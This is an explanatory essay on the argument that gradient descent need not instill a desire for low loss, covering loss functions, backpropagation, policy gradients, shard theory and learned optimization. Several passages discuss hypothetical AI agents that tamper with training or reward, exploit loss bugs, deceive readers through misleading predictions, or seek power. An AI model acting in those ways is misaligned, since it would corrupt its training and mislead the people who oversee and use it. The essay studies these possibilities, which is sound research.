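# The credit-assignment argument that gradient descent cannot instill a desire for low loss

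## How a next-token predictor is trained

The credit-assignment argument concerns neural networks that learn to predict text. Training changes such a network in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicts. According to the argument, this procedure does not by itself make the network want low loss, because each step strengthens computation that already helped prediction, and that computation may never have included anything about the loss.

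### From text to a loss

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly match words, but German tokens tend to be shorter. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

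The system is a network of small computing units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights and produces one number. The weights are the stored numbers that training adjusts. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and learned from more than 15 trillion tokens. The activations are the numbers that the units produce as they process a particular text. A new prompt changes the activations but not the weights.

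At the end of this computation, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, called the output distribution, by raising the number e to each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the text so far is "She poured the coffee into the" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "mug", "cup" and "pot", with scores of 0, 0.92 and 0.41. Raising e to these powers gives about 1, 2.5 and 1.5, which add up to 5, so the probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. To generate text, a program draws a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

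Training needs a measure of how good the predicted distribution was, usually the cross-entropy loss. This loss compares a target distribution with the predicted one by multiplying each token's target probability by the logarithm of its predicted probability, adding up the products and reversing the sign. For text, the token that came next has a target probability of 1 and every other token has 0, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. If that token was "mug", with a predicted probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. A predicted probability of 0.5 would have given a loss of 0.69, 0.01 would have given 4.61, and 1 would have given 0. The training program averages the loss over all the positions in a batch of text.

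After each position, the program supplies the real text, whatever the network predicted. If the network favored "cup" and the text had "mug", the next prediction still starts from "mug". This practice, called teacher forcing, matters for questions about motives because it prevents a prediction from affecting what the network reads next during this kind of training. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, treats such independence as a general assumption of supervised learning (learning from given right answers) that fails in reinforcement learning, where a system's actions affect the inputs it receives later.

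### From the loss to the weights

The next job is to find out how each weight should change. It starts at the output. The gradient of the loss on the scores is a list with one number per token, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that token's score went up slightly. With cross-entropy and softmax the list takes a very simple form, which *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) derives in two lines. Written in terms of the scores, the loss is minus the score of the correct token, plus the logarithm of the sum of e raised to every score. Differentiating with respect to any one score leaves

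gradient on a token's score = predicted probability − target.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the same result as the difference between the probability the model assigned and what happened. For the coffee example, the gradient is (0.2 − 1, 0.5 − 0, 0.3 − 0), or (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3). The negative entry means a higher score for "mug" would lower the loss. The positive entries mean higher scores for "cup" and "pot" would raise it, and the entry for "cup" is larger because the model gave it more probability. If the training program could adjust the scores directly, it could lower the loss by moving each score by a tenth of its gradient in the opposite direction.

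| | "mug" (correct) | "cup" | "pot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Target | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient on the score | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Change in the score | +0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Probability after | 0.220 | 0.484 | 0.296 |

The loss falls from 1.61 to 1.51.

The network computes the scores using its weights, so the program has to carry the gradient back from the scores to the weights. It does this with backpropagation, an efficient application of the chain rule of calculus that works from the last layer to the first. The gradient for a weight connecting a unit in the last layer before the scores to the score of "mug" is the gradient on that score multiplied by the unit's activation. If the gradient on the score is −0.8 and the activation is 2, the weight's gradient is −0.8 × 2 = −1.6. If the activation is 0, the weight's gradient is 0 and this example does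 not change the weight.

The unit's own activation gets a gradient too. If its weights to the three scores are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, multiplying each by the gradient on the matching score and adding the results gives −0.4 − 0.1 + 0.03 = −0.47, so the loss would have been lower if the unit had been more active. Backpropagation uses that −0.47 in the layer below as it used the −0.8 above, and continues down to the first layer, until every weight in the network has a gradient. The program then takes a gradient step, moving all the weights at once by a small multiple of their gradients, in the direction that lowers the loss on the current examples fastest. (Optimizers in practical use, such as Adam, rescale these moves but start from the same gradients.) The program then repeats the process with the next batch.

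The network never receives its loss in this loop. After the network has produced its output, the training program computes the loss from that output and the token that came next. *Taming the Cross Entropy Loss* (2018) points out that the value of the loss has no effect on training, since backpropagation uses only the gradient. If the program added 5 to every loss, the training log would show 6.61 instead of 1.61, and every weight would change exactly as before. After training, people can run the model without computing a loss.

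A transformer, the usual kind of network for language, could work out something like its own loss on tokens it has already read. It receives each correct token as ordinary text one position after predicting it, and it can use its own activations from earlier positions. Whether networks actually estimate their loss this way is a question for experiments.

### Credit assignment

Backpropagation is one solution to the credit assignment problem, which Schmidhuber traces to Marvin Minsky's work of 1963. Schmidhuber describes the problem as finding which modifiable parts of a learning system are responsible for its success or failure, and which changes to them would improve performance. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey, compares this to working out which moves in a chess game did most to win or lose it. One can assign credit to the units in a network, but the survey finds the notion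 most useful when applied to parameters (in effect, the weights), because learning changes the connections between units.

Credit assignment gets harder as the causal chain gets longer. A weight in the first layer of a deep network affects the loss only through all the layers above it, and Schmidhuber describes deep learning as assigning credit accurately across many such stages. The gradient solves this problem in a limited sense. It measures how the loss on the current batch would respond to a tiny change in each weight, with all the other weights held still. It does not measure whether a quite different network would have done better.

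Writers on AI motives often use the term "credit assignment" more loosely. In Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, where the argument first appeared, credit assignment picks out the "thoughts and decisions" that led to a reward and makes them more likely in similar situations. Backpropagation only computes one number per weight, and a single weight may take part in many computations, so any statement about which thoughts a gradient step strengthens is an interpretation of those numbers.

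### Pretraining and post-training

Jurafsky and Martin divide the training of a modern language model into four stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, and the result is a base model. Instruction tuning continues the training with the same cross-entropy loss on instructions paired with good responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses in which people or another model chose one and rejected the other, and trains the network to produce the chosen kind. The last stage is reinforcement learning on problems with a clear right answer, such as mathematics. Everything after pretraining is usually called post-training.

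*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares a base model with a post-trained one on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order from that September, and fragments of reference text about plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been post-trained, answers in two sentences and stops.

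If a desire for low prediction loss arose, it would most naturally arise in pretraining, where that loss is the only training signal. The chat models most people use have also had considerable training on preferences and rewards. Finding a motive in one of them would not by itself show which stage of training produced it, so a base model is a cleaner test of claims about prediction.

### Reward and the policy gradient

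Turner's essay was about reward, so its argument has to cross from one training signal to another. In reinforcement learning a model acts and something outside it scores the result with a number, the reward. For a language model the action is the text it writes. The scorer may be a second network that imitates human preferences, a set of software tests or a program that checks a mathematical answer. The model in its role as chooser of actions is the policy, written π, and policy-gradient methods adjust its weights according to the rule

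change in weights ∝ R × ∇ log π(a | s).

Here s is the situation, a is the action the model took, and R is the reward. Lambert explains that the first factor is a score for how good the action was, and the second is the direction in weight space that makes the action more likely. The update therefore makes the action more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative. The simplest method of this kind, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. It usually subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward, from R, so that only actions with better-than-average results become more likely.

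Suppose the three-token model samples "cup" and earns a reward of 1. The push on the scores is the reward times the difference between a vector with 1 for "cup" and 0 for the other tokens and the vector of probabilities. This gives (−0.2, 0.5, −0.3), which raises the score of "cup" and lowers the others. If every token earned the same reward, the pushes would cancel on average. More generally, the factor multiplying the reward averages zero, so a weight changes on average only if the reward is correlated with that factor, as Fiete notes in the MIT lecture slides *REINFORCE, synaptic learning from perturbations*.

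The two signals are closely related. Slides from a Stanford course (2026) describe the policy gradient as the gradient for imitation, weighted by reward, and pretraining imitates text token by token. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the cross-entropy gradient equals a policy gradient for a one-step episode in which the correct token gets a reward of 1 divided by its current probability and every other token gets 0. In the coffee example, "mug" would get 1/0.2 = 5. The model would sample "mug" a fifth of the time, each time with a push of 5 × (0.8, −0.5, −0.3), so the average push is (0.8, −0.5, −0.3). This is the loss gradient with its signs reversed, because training lowers a loss and raises a reward.

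This result supports extending the argument from reward to loss, at least where the argument rests on the form of a single update. But the two kinds of training differ in other respects. Pretraining never samples a token. The text supplies the right answer at every position, so each prediction gets its own correction. A reinforcement-learning episode may run to thousands of tokens and end in one reward, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that it is then hard to know which tokens were responsible for the outcome. Some methods give every token in the response the same score, as Lambert describes, while others train an extra network to estimate a separate value for each. Credit is therefore much coarser under reward than under prediction loss, and a token that contributed nothing to a success can be made more likely along with the ones that did.

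## What wanting low loss would mean

Training lowers a network's loss, but people disagree about whether it could also make the network want low loss. A network can have a low loss, or contain information about its loss, without wanting anything, so "want" needs a definition that experiments could test.

### Four uses of the word "loss"

In a separate essay, Turner distinguishes four things that people mean by "loss". One is the physical computation that happens when a line of code runs on a chip during training, which produces a stream of numbers and changes the network. Another is the mathematical function, which has the same properties whether or not a computer evaluates it. A proof that cross-entropy varies smoothly with the predicted probabilities, for example, is about this function.

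People also speak of a loss as representing a goal, for example when they ask for a loss function "aligned with" writing good novels. Turner would drop this usage because it is too vague. It could mean that a system can reach a low physical loss only by writing a good novel, that only text from good novels minimizes the function in some idealized version of the problem, or that training on this loss produces a model that people can easily prompt for good novels. Any of these could be true without the others.

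The credit-assignment argument is about the remaining usage, in which an agent wants to minimize its loss. Turner points out that even in such an agent, the desire for low loss would be separate from the loss computations that updated it. In the coffee example, the training program computed a loss of 1.61 for "mug". A plan to lower such losses would be a different computation, carried out inside the network.

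### From low loss to a desire for it

Four states of a network are easy to confuse: achieving low loss, representing its loss, using that representation as information, and being motivated by it.

Achieving low loss is the simplest to check, by running the network on text it has not seen and averaging its loss. This measures only outputs, so it doesn't show whether the network wants low loss. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) observe in *Discovering Agents* that a rock that fits a pipe is very good at stopping water, but only by accident.

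A network represents its loss if some of its activations track a version of that loss and later computation can use them. The easiest version to track is surprise, the loss on a token that the network has already read. Researchers usually look for such a representation with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off the activations. But a probe could easily seem to detect surprise when it had only learned to spot rare words, which tend to have higher loss than common ones. A fair test would compare the same word in different contexts, such as "mug" after "She poured the coffee into the" and "mug" after "The senator voted against the". The probe should also track this network's errors rather than those of another network reading the same text.

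Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets a stricter standard, under which activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. For questions about motives, it helps to distinguish the information a network contains from the information it uses, because some of it may have no effect on behavior. Harding tests for use by removing the information, leaving the activations otherwise unchanged, and seeing how the system then behaves.

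Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran an experiment of this kind with a probe for truth. They instructed the chat model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements incorrectly. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as combinations of simpler features, drawn from a set of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely they lined up with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested removal on the other half, the gap narrowed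 to 12% for shared features against 8.5% for probe-only features.

Probes can also miss information that a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa: Lessons from Interpreting Counting ViTs* (2025) examines vision networks that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the activations at an object's position changed the network's count, although probes recovered little about the count from those activations. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately, but swapping the activations had no effect. So a predictor may use surprise even if a probe finds no trace of it.

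A predictor that uses its surprise might still be doing nothing except modeling text. Suppose "She poured the coffee into the" continues with "piano", a token to which the network gave a tiny probability. Its large surprise is evidence that the text is a surreal story or a garbled web page, so it should spread its next probabilities more widely. Removing the surprise signal would make the network's predictions worse, so the network would pass Harding's test for use. But it would be using its own error as a clue to what comes next, as a forecaster uses a fall in air pressure.

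A loss-motivated network would choose outputs because it expected them to give low loss, even where this differed from modeling the text. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects, which suggests a test for such a motive. Their example is a mouse that starts between two squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. Heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left gets it with probability 0.3. If someone changes the 0.9 to 0.1 and the mouse learns of it, the mouse heads left, so it counts as an agent. A rock in a pipe does not, because it stays the same when the pipe gets wider.

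For a text predictor, the equivalent is to change how the loss depends on the output without changing the text. Suppose a bug makes the training program score the coffee sentence as though the next token were always "pot". The text still has "mug", "cup" and "pot" in the usual proportions, and the network has information about the bug. A network that models the text keeps its probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and gets a loss of −ln 0.3 = 1.20 every time, while a loss-motivated network raises "pot" to 0.99 and gets a loss of 0.01.

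The weights must stay fixed during this test, because further training with the bug in place would push any network toward "pot", whatever it wanted. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about thermostats. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. By their definition, the process of training a reinforcement-learning system is an agent, but the resulting policy generally is not, because it no longer adapts.

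A language model with frozen weights can still respond to news in its prompt, so the test is possible in principle, but the results would need careful interpretation. A base model that reads about the bug and switches to "pot" may just be predicting how a document about such a bug would continue. A chat model that switches may be following what it takes to be an instruction. A model that does not switch may lack the ability to do so. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioral tests with probes partly because consistent failure can come from limited capability.

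Behavior can also fit too many goals to show which one a system has. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes a mouse that cannot reach the cheese, so pursuing it looks the same as wandering at random. Similarly, teacher forcing prevents a predictor's outputs in pretraining from changing what it reads next, so its behavior there cannot show whether it would prefer easier text.

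### Low loss on what?

Even a network that passed the test could want any of several things. Leo Gao, whom Turner quotes, made this point about reward. One policy might rewrite the reward function, another might overwrite the register (the place in memory that holds the result), and a third might make a particular transistor misfire. Each would have a preference about a different physical fact. For loss, Turner similarly distinguishes wanting a low number in the register from wanting predictions to match the text.

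A network that wants accurate predictions might care only about the current token, or about its predictions over a long future. Since most use of a model happens after training, it might instead care about the loss its output would get if this were training. To see how these aims differ, suppose a flaw in the training program makes it record a loss of 0 whenever the network outputs a score too large for the computer to store.

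| What the network wants | Does it exploit the flaw? | Does it predict worse now to make later text easier? | What can it aim at after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low number in the register | Yes | Only if it also cares about later numbers | Nothing, unless a program computes a loss |
| Accuracy on this token | No | No | The real next token, if there is one |
| Accuracy over a long future | Only if this helps later predictions | Yes | All the text it will have to predict |
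| The loss this output would get in training | Yes, if it cares about the recorded loss | No | The same thing as during training |

In *Training Goals for Large Language Models*, Treutlein calls a model's cognition myopic if it optimizes only the next prediction and ignores how that prediction affects later text or loss. A non-myopic predictor might output text that hacks the training process to make every later example easy. But Treutlein adds that myopia would not rule out tampering. A myopic model that cared about the physical loss would exploit a flaw that let it lower its immediate loss, even without a long-term plan.

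*Prediction Can Be Outer Aligned at Optimum* (Finnveden, 2021) considers which of these aims ordinary training favors. A system that minimized its total loss over the history of the world might well take over the world to feed itself easy questions. Finnveden thinks supervised learning selects for the narrower aim of answering each question correctly. Suppose answering X always brings a small penalty, followed by ten easy questions. Every time the network answers X, the update still pushes it away from X, so in the long run it should stop. A commenter tentatively agreed about plain gradient descent, but thought the common practice of running training many times and keeping the settings that worked best could favor continuing to answer X.

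All these aims have a further gap, which the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo found by asking what the base objective of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was. The base objective is the criterion by which training selects among possible networks. Kokotajlo wanted to know what it would look like for GPT-3 to do badly by that criterion after training, and found several candidates for the criterion:

- Predict the next word.
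- Predict the next word, supposing that this is typical internet text from 2019.
- Predict the next word, supposing that this is a random sample from the training dataset, with the weights that OpenAI used.
- Predict the next word, supposing that this is a random sample from the part of the dataset that GPT-3 actually saw.

The versions that mention the dataset are closest to what happened in training. But they give no score to prompts from outside the dataset, so GPT-3 could never do badly on one by those standards. The broader versions cover new prompts, but nothing in the training run favors one broader version over another. This is because two networks that agree on every example in the dataset have the same training loss, however much they differ elsewhere.

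One person who replied to Kokotajlo saw no problem here, because there is no fact about what signal GPT-3 received on text it never trained on, only about what it would have received. Another person called it the wrong question and proposed asking what kind of model the developers wanted and why their training should produce it. Kokotajlo answered that the ambiguity was itself worrying, because a network that optimized one reasonable reading could do badly according to the others.

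The desire is as ambiguous as the objective. A network that wants a low value for the loss its output "would get in training" needs some idea of which training, on which text. One option Finnveden suggests is to use the continuation that humans would expect if they became very good at predicting the training text. Another is to imagine all the ways history could have gone since, say, the start of the internet, keep those in which someone trained the same network on the same data, and average over the test sets in those histories. These proposals can give different answers for a new prompt, and a commenter on the essay concluded that "prediction" is not a clearly specified target until someone chooses a prior, an initial weighting of the possibilities.

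### Three predictors and a prompt from 2050

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) list nine possibilities for what a language model might be internally. They expect four to fall short as models become more capable: a loose collection of heuristics, a model of which tokens follow which, a simulator that picks from a stock of human characters, and an agent that pursues a stand-in for prediction, such as correct grammar. The other five are an agent that minimizes its cross-entropy loss, an agent that maximizes long-run accuracy, a deceptive agent that seeks power, a general inductor (which weighs every computable hypothesis about where its data comes from), and a predictive model of the world. They consider the prediction goal simple enough to make honest predictors relatively likely.

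Hubinger and colleagues compare the candidates by asking which "camera" each one tracks and how it gets from what it expects the camera to show to an output. A camera here is any process that turns the world into data. For a language model, it includes people writing web pages, a program collecting and filtering those pages, and another program splitting them into tokens.

The agent that minimizes cross-entropy assumes it is in training, because after training there is no training set for the current prompt to belong to. It tracks which examples are in that set and picks the output with the lowest expected loss. The agent that maximizes long-run accuracy tracks the prompts it will receive over a long period and their correct continuations, and picks a whole policy for answering them. The predictive model tracks some physical source of data, such as whatever appears on certain websites from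 2015 to 2022, and outputs what that source would most likely show next, without comparing outputs by their loss. On familiar text, all three can give the same predictions.

Each agent now sees the opening of a newspaper article dated March 2050, although the training text ended in 2022. The cross-entropy agent has to decide how such an article could have got into a training set. It might be fiction written before 2022, or the training set might contain real articles from later years. For example, the agent might give these explanations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and expect the next word to be "Mars" with probability 0.3 in the fiction and 0.02 in a real article. Its best output for "Mars" would then be 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.272, because reporting its own probabilities gives the lowest expected loss.

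The predictive model gives 0.3 if its camera stops in 2022, because then the article can only be fiction. If its camera extends to the real websites of 2050, it gives a value close to 0.02. If it is as unsure as the cross-entropy agent, it gives 0.272 too. The output here depends much more on where the camera ends than on whether the network wants low loss.

The long-run agent may behave quite differently, because people will read its article and some will act on it or write about it. If a misleading prediction adds 2 units of loss now but reduces the loss on each of the next 1,000 tokens by 0.01, the agent's total loss falls by 8 units. Hubinger and colleagues accept that such an agent might deceive people, and treat this agent as mostly a special case of the deceptive agent.

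They also asked versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic, varying the dates. One version often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, but it was inconsistent. It could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues tentatively concluded that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. This finding concerns the model's camera, and it is as consistent with a cross-entropy agent as with a predictive model.

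A change in the scoring would better distinguish the cross-entropy agent from the predictive model. Suppose the prompt also contained convincing evidence that the training program scores every word of a future-dated article as though it were "the", without changing the articles themselves. If the cross-entropy agent cared about the loss that the program records, it would put almost all its probability on "the", while the predictive model would continue to predict news from 2050.

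## The argument, its premises and its origin

A predictive model and an agent that minimizes cross-entropy can make the same predictions on every training text, so a low training loss does not show which of them training produced. The credit-assignment argument instead concerns how a desire for low loss could have developed, one gradient step at a time. Turner first developed this argument about reward.

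### Pizza, trash and a blue wall

Turner published *Reward is not the optimization target* in July 2022. Turner completed a PhD on reinforcement-learning theory still believing that trained agents try to maximize reward, and credits the later change of mind to many conversations with the researcher Quintin Pope.

In the essay, a reward optimizer is an agent that gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose reward over completing its task if it could have only one. Turner expected deep reinforcement learning not to produce agents that value reward for its own sake and above other things. A 2023 note limits the essay to policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which do not plan with a model of the world.

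The essay's main example is a person who gets pizza with friends after work. The taste of a bite triggers reward in the brain, and credit assignment then picks out the thoughts and decisions that led to it. These might include looking forward to the evening, knowing that the pizza shop is nearby, taking out a wallet after ordering at a cash register, and biting when a slice is close to the mouth. These thoughts and decisions become more likely in similar situations. Because none of them is about reward, the person gets better at obtaining pizza without coming to care more about reward.

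In Turner's example, the person could still come to desire reward if they had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding". That thought also came before the reward, so credit assignment strengthens it, and after enough such meals the person may start acting for the sake of reward. Turner even thinks that most people, unless very hungry, would choose the pleasure without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure.

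Turner thinks the word "reward" misleads people because it suggests pleasure, and replaces it with "cognition-updater" in the next example. Whenever a robot puts trash in a can, a person presses a button that triggers an update to the robot's network. The network is probably processing the trash and the can while the robot works, so the updates strengthen rules such as "if there is trash near the center of view, grab it". Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates. It could press the button itself, which would make it more likely to press it again. Turner sees no reason for the robot to want to do this, because no earlier update strengthened a decision made for the sake of an update. The robot also has a reason to leave the button alone, because becoming a button-presser would stop it from putting trash away, which is what it cares about.

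Only part of this carries over to text prediction. A predictor also has a history of updates, so one can ask what those updates strengthened. But the robot has a reason to avoid the button only if it can foresee how an experience would change it and can avoid that experience. A predictor in pretraining cannot avoid any text, because the training program supplies the text.

Turner's case also relies on agents not trying every action. Some reinforcement-learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward, but Turner points out that the proofs assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive. If the robot pressed the button by accident early in training, the update would make another press more likely, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effects. In pretraining, the network gets a correction to the score of every token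 at every position, so it does not need to try a token to learn about it. But if a bug in the training program would record a loss of 0 for an oversized score, and the network never outputs such a score, no gradient step pushes it to exploit the bug.

Turner anticipates the objection that a robot might think about reward from the start. It might think "if putting trash away will lead to reward, grab it", and the update would strengthen that thought. Turner replies by asking why a robot in a room with a blue wall would not think "if putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue, grab it", and come to care about blue walls. Anyone who expects early thoughts about reward has to explain where they would come from.

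The comparison is not quite fair, because the wall stays blue whatever the robot does. Thinking about the wall therefore cannot help the robot choose an action, whereas predicting its reward would. Turner replies by putting the burden of proof on people who expect thoughts about reward to begin, but does not show that these thoughts would be useless once they had begun. Turner has since accepted that pretraining on text could supply them before reinforcement learning starts.

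### Shard theory

The essay belongs to a series, *Shard Theory* (2022), by Pope, Turner and colleagues. When Pope appeared on the podcast AXRP (2023), the host Daniel Filan described shard theory as a perspective focused on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. Shard theory's central idea is that training builds many separate motives, or shards, each active in certain contexts.

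CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research center where Turner was a postdoc, illustrates this with friendship. Seeing a friend smile triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. This creates an influence on later decisions that becomes active in similar situations.

Turner expects generally intelligent agents to care about reward among many other things, but less strongly, because training would already have built motives for things like putting trash away. Turner also notes, on the other side, that if an agent trains on many kinds of task, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, a motive for reward could help with all of them, while a motive specific to mazes would help only with mazes. This matters for language models because pretraining covers an enormous range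 of text, and a desire for low loss, if it helped at all, could help with all of it.

The credit-assignment argument does not depend on shard theory. It would apply in the same way to a network that contained no motives, only computations that predict text.

### Forerunners and a dispute over priority

Eric Drexler similarly argued, in a 2019 report that describes advanced AI as a collection of services, that rewards guide the training of agents but are not sources of value to them. One of his examples is a system that learns to play several Atari games. Scores from different games are not comparable, so researchers cannot add them up as a single measure of value, and have to keep adjusting them to make them work as training signals. When a reader quoted these passages, Turner acknowledged that Drexler had made the points well before the 2022 essay.

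Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system was optimized to do from any goal the system itself pursues. For example, people have optimized bottle caps to keep water in bottles, but a bottle cap does not search for ways to do this. A neural network might not search either, or it might run its own search, with an objective that differs from the training objective.

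Mikulik, one of the paper's five authors, gave an informal version of the argument in *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019). A policy chooses each action without access to the reward. The training program normally uses the reward only between actions, to adjust the policy. Mikulik concludes that the reward function itself cannot be the policy's objective, and that at best the policy has an internal objective that accurately represents the reward. A predictor has no direct access to its loss either, so a desire for low loss would also require an internal representation of the loss.

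Hubinger and colleagues (2019) also suggest that networks may start by pursuing proxies and move closer to the training objective later. Gradient descent adjusts each weight given the current state of the others, so a new piece of computation is useful only if the pieces it depends on already work, and pieces with few dependencies tend to develop first. Suppose a cleaning robot gets reward for clean rooms. To pursue a proxy such as sweeping up dust, it needs a model of how its movements affect dust. Pursuing reward also requires a model of how sweeping affects reward, which would be no use to a robot that could not yet sweep.

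They also find it plausible that, with enough varied training, a network would eventually represent the training objective in full, but they do not think the network would have to adopt it as a goal.

After Turner's essay appeared, one of the 2019 authors commented that its basic point was already entirely in their paper. The author held that a reward function affects a network only by reinforcing computations, and that this idea was central to the paper's account of deception, in which training reinforces a network that performs well because it understands how training works. Turner answered that the paper calls reward an "objective" and mostly discusses what training selects for, without spelling out which computations an update reinforces. The author considered "objective" a matter of terminology, but accepted that the paper might not have communicated the idea well. Both had found that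 people who knew their work still made the mistake it was meant to correct. Turner later reread Mikulik's essay, was pleasantly surprised, and gave earlier writers more credit.

By 2019, published work had clearly distinguished what training optimizes from what a network wants, and had also proposed that gradient descent builds on what is already in the network. Turner's essay adds a way to apply these ideas, which is to list the thoughts that led up to a particular reward and ask whether any of them were about reward.

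### The argument for prediction loss

Turner's essay discusses loss only briefly, stating that a similar lesson applies to the updates that loss signals provide. This remark supports Turner's claim that reward is a source of updates and not a measure of how good an outcome is, but it does not directly support the claim about what agents will value. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner writes that loss functions "chisel circuits" and do not have to directly reflect what the developers want. The version below goes further by applying a claim about whether agents will want reward to the question of whether predictors will want low loss.

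1. A gradient step strengthens computations that already helped the network to predict.
2. A desire for low loss needs a loss representation, so a gradient step can strengthen the desire only if the network already has one.
3. Even then, a gradient step strengthens the desire only if choosing outputs for their expected loss improves predictions beyond what the network's other computations achieve.

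A desire for low loss therefore develops only if the network already represents its loss and would predict better by aiming to lower it.

The argument about reward may not apply unchanged to loss. In the discussion of the essay, Turner said that supervised learning seems very different from reinforcement learning, because it provides exact gradients toward the right output. Pretraining is therefore less likely to strengthen a stray computation that contributed nothing.

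The conclusion follows only if gradient steps strengthen only the computations that helped lower the loss. But when several computations share a weight, increasing it because one of them helped may also strengthen another that did not. Turner also weakened the corresponding claim about reward in November 2022, because reward can do more than reinforce existing computations.

A loss-motivated network chooses outputs because it expects them to produce low loss, so almost by definition it must represent loss internally. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer is looser, since it covers any agent that reliably makes certain choices, even one with no explicit representation of reward. Similarly, a large collection of habits could make a predictor behave in every test as though it wanted low loss. The numbered argument does not rule out such a predictor.

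An example shows what it means to improve on the network's other computations. Suppose an internal unit has an activation of 2 on certain texts and 0 on all others. On those texts the network gives "mug" a probability of 0.5, and "mug" comes next half the time. A weight connects the unit to the score of "mug". The weight's gradient is 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1 when "mug" comes next and 2 × (0.5 − 0) = +1 when another token does. These gradients average to zero, so training has no net effect on the weight. The unit may carry accurate information, but the rest of the network already uses whatever part of it helps predict "mug".

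Now suppose "mug" comes next in three of four of these texts, while the network still gives it a probability of 0.5. The average gradient is (3 × (−1) + 1)/4 = −0.5, so training increases the weight. In general, a weight from a unit to a token's score changes on average only if the unit's activation is correlated with the network's remaining errors on that token.

Even if the unit represented surprise, this growth would not amount to a desire, because the network might only be using its past errors as a clue to the next token. A desire would grow only if the improvement came from comparing possible outputs by the loss they would bring. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected to Turner that policies which choose actions for their expected reward will tend to outperform policies that just try to do the task. If the same held for loss, training would often meet the condition in the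 third premise.

### Selected for low loss

The fact that training selects for low loss does not imply that the resulting network wants low loss, although this inference is a much shorter argument for the opposite view. Turner considers the same inference invalid when people make it about reward. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet few people try to spread as many copies of their genes as possible. One such case shows that being selected for something does not imply wanting it, although a selected system may still want it for some other reason.

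The inference fails because training scores a network on its outputs, not on its reasons for producing them. Turner describes an agent that gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, where the goal is also the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects equally strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Mikulik describes an agent trained in mazes with red exit doors, then moved to mazes where the doors are blue and red objects lie elsewhere. It might head for the doors, fail to navigate and walk into walls, or competently find the red objects every time. Agents with any of these three behaviors could have had the same record in training.

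Training may fail to distinguish between two goals even when information that could separate them is available. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) imagine an environment in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The reward comes when the lamp lights, so anyone who looked at the timing could tell that the reward was for the light. But an agent that wants to press buttons and an agent that wants light both press the button as often as they can, so selecting on behavior cannot favor one over the other.

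In reinforcement learning, reward often fails to match performance on the intended task, because human judges make mistakes and the programs that assign reward have loopholes. Selection can then favor an agent that pursues reward. In pretraining, the loss matches the intended task much more closely because, unless there is a bug, a prediction gets a low loss exactly when it gives the actual next token a high probability. Selection in pretraining therefore neither favors nor disfavors a desire for low loss.

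*Two Notions of a Goal* (2025), which discusses Turner's essay, distinguishes the success metric that training uses to adjust an agent from the target states that the agent pursues. When training ends, the adjustment stops, but the model continues to choose actions. In people, the two processes run at the same time, which may be one reason they are easy to confuse.

### Three conclusions of different strength

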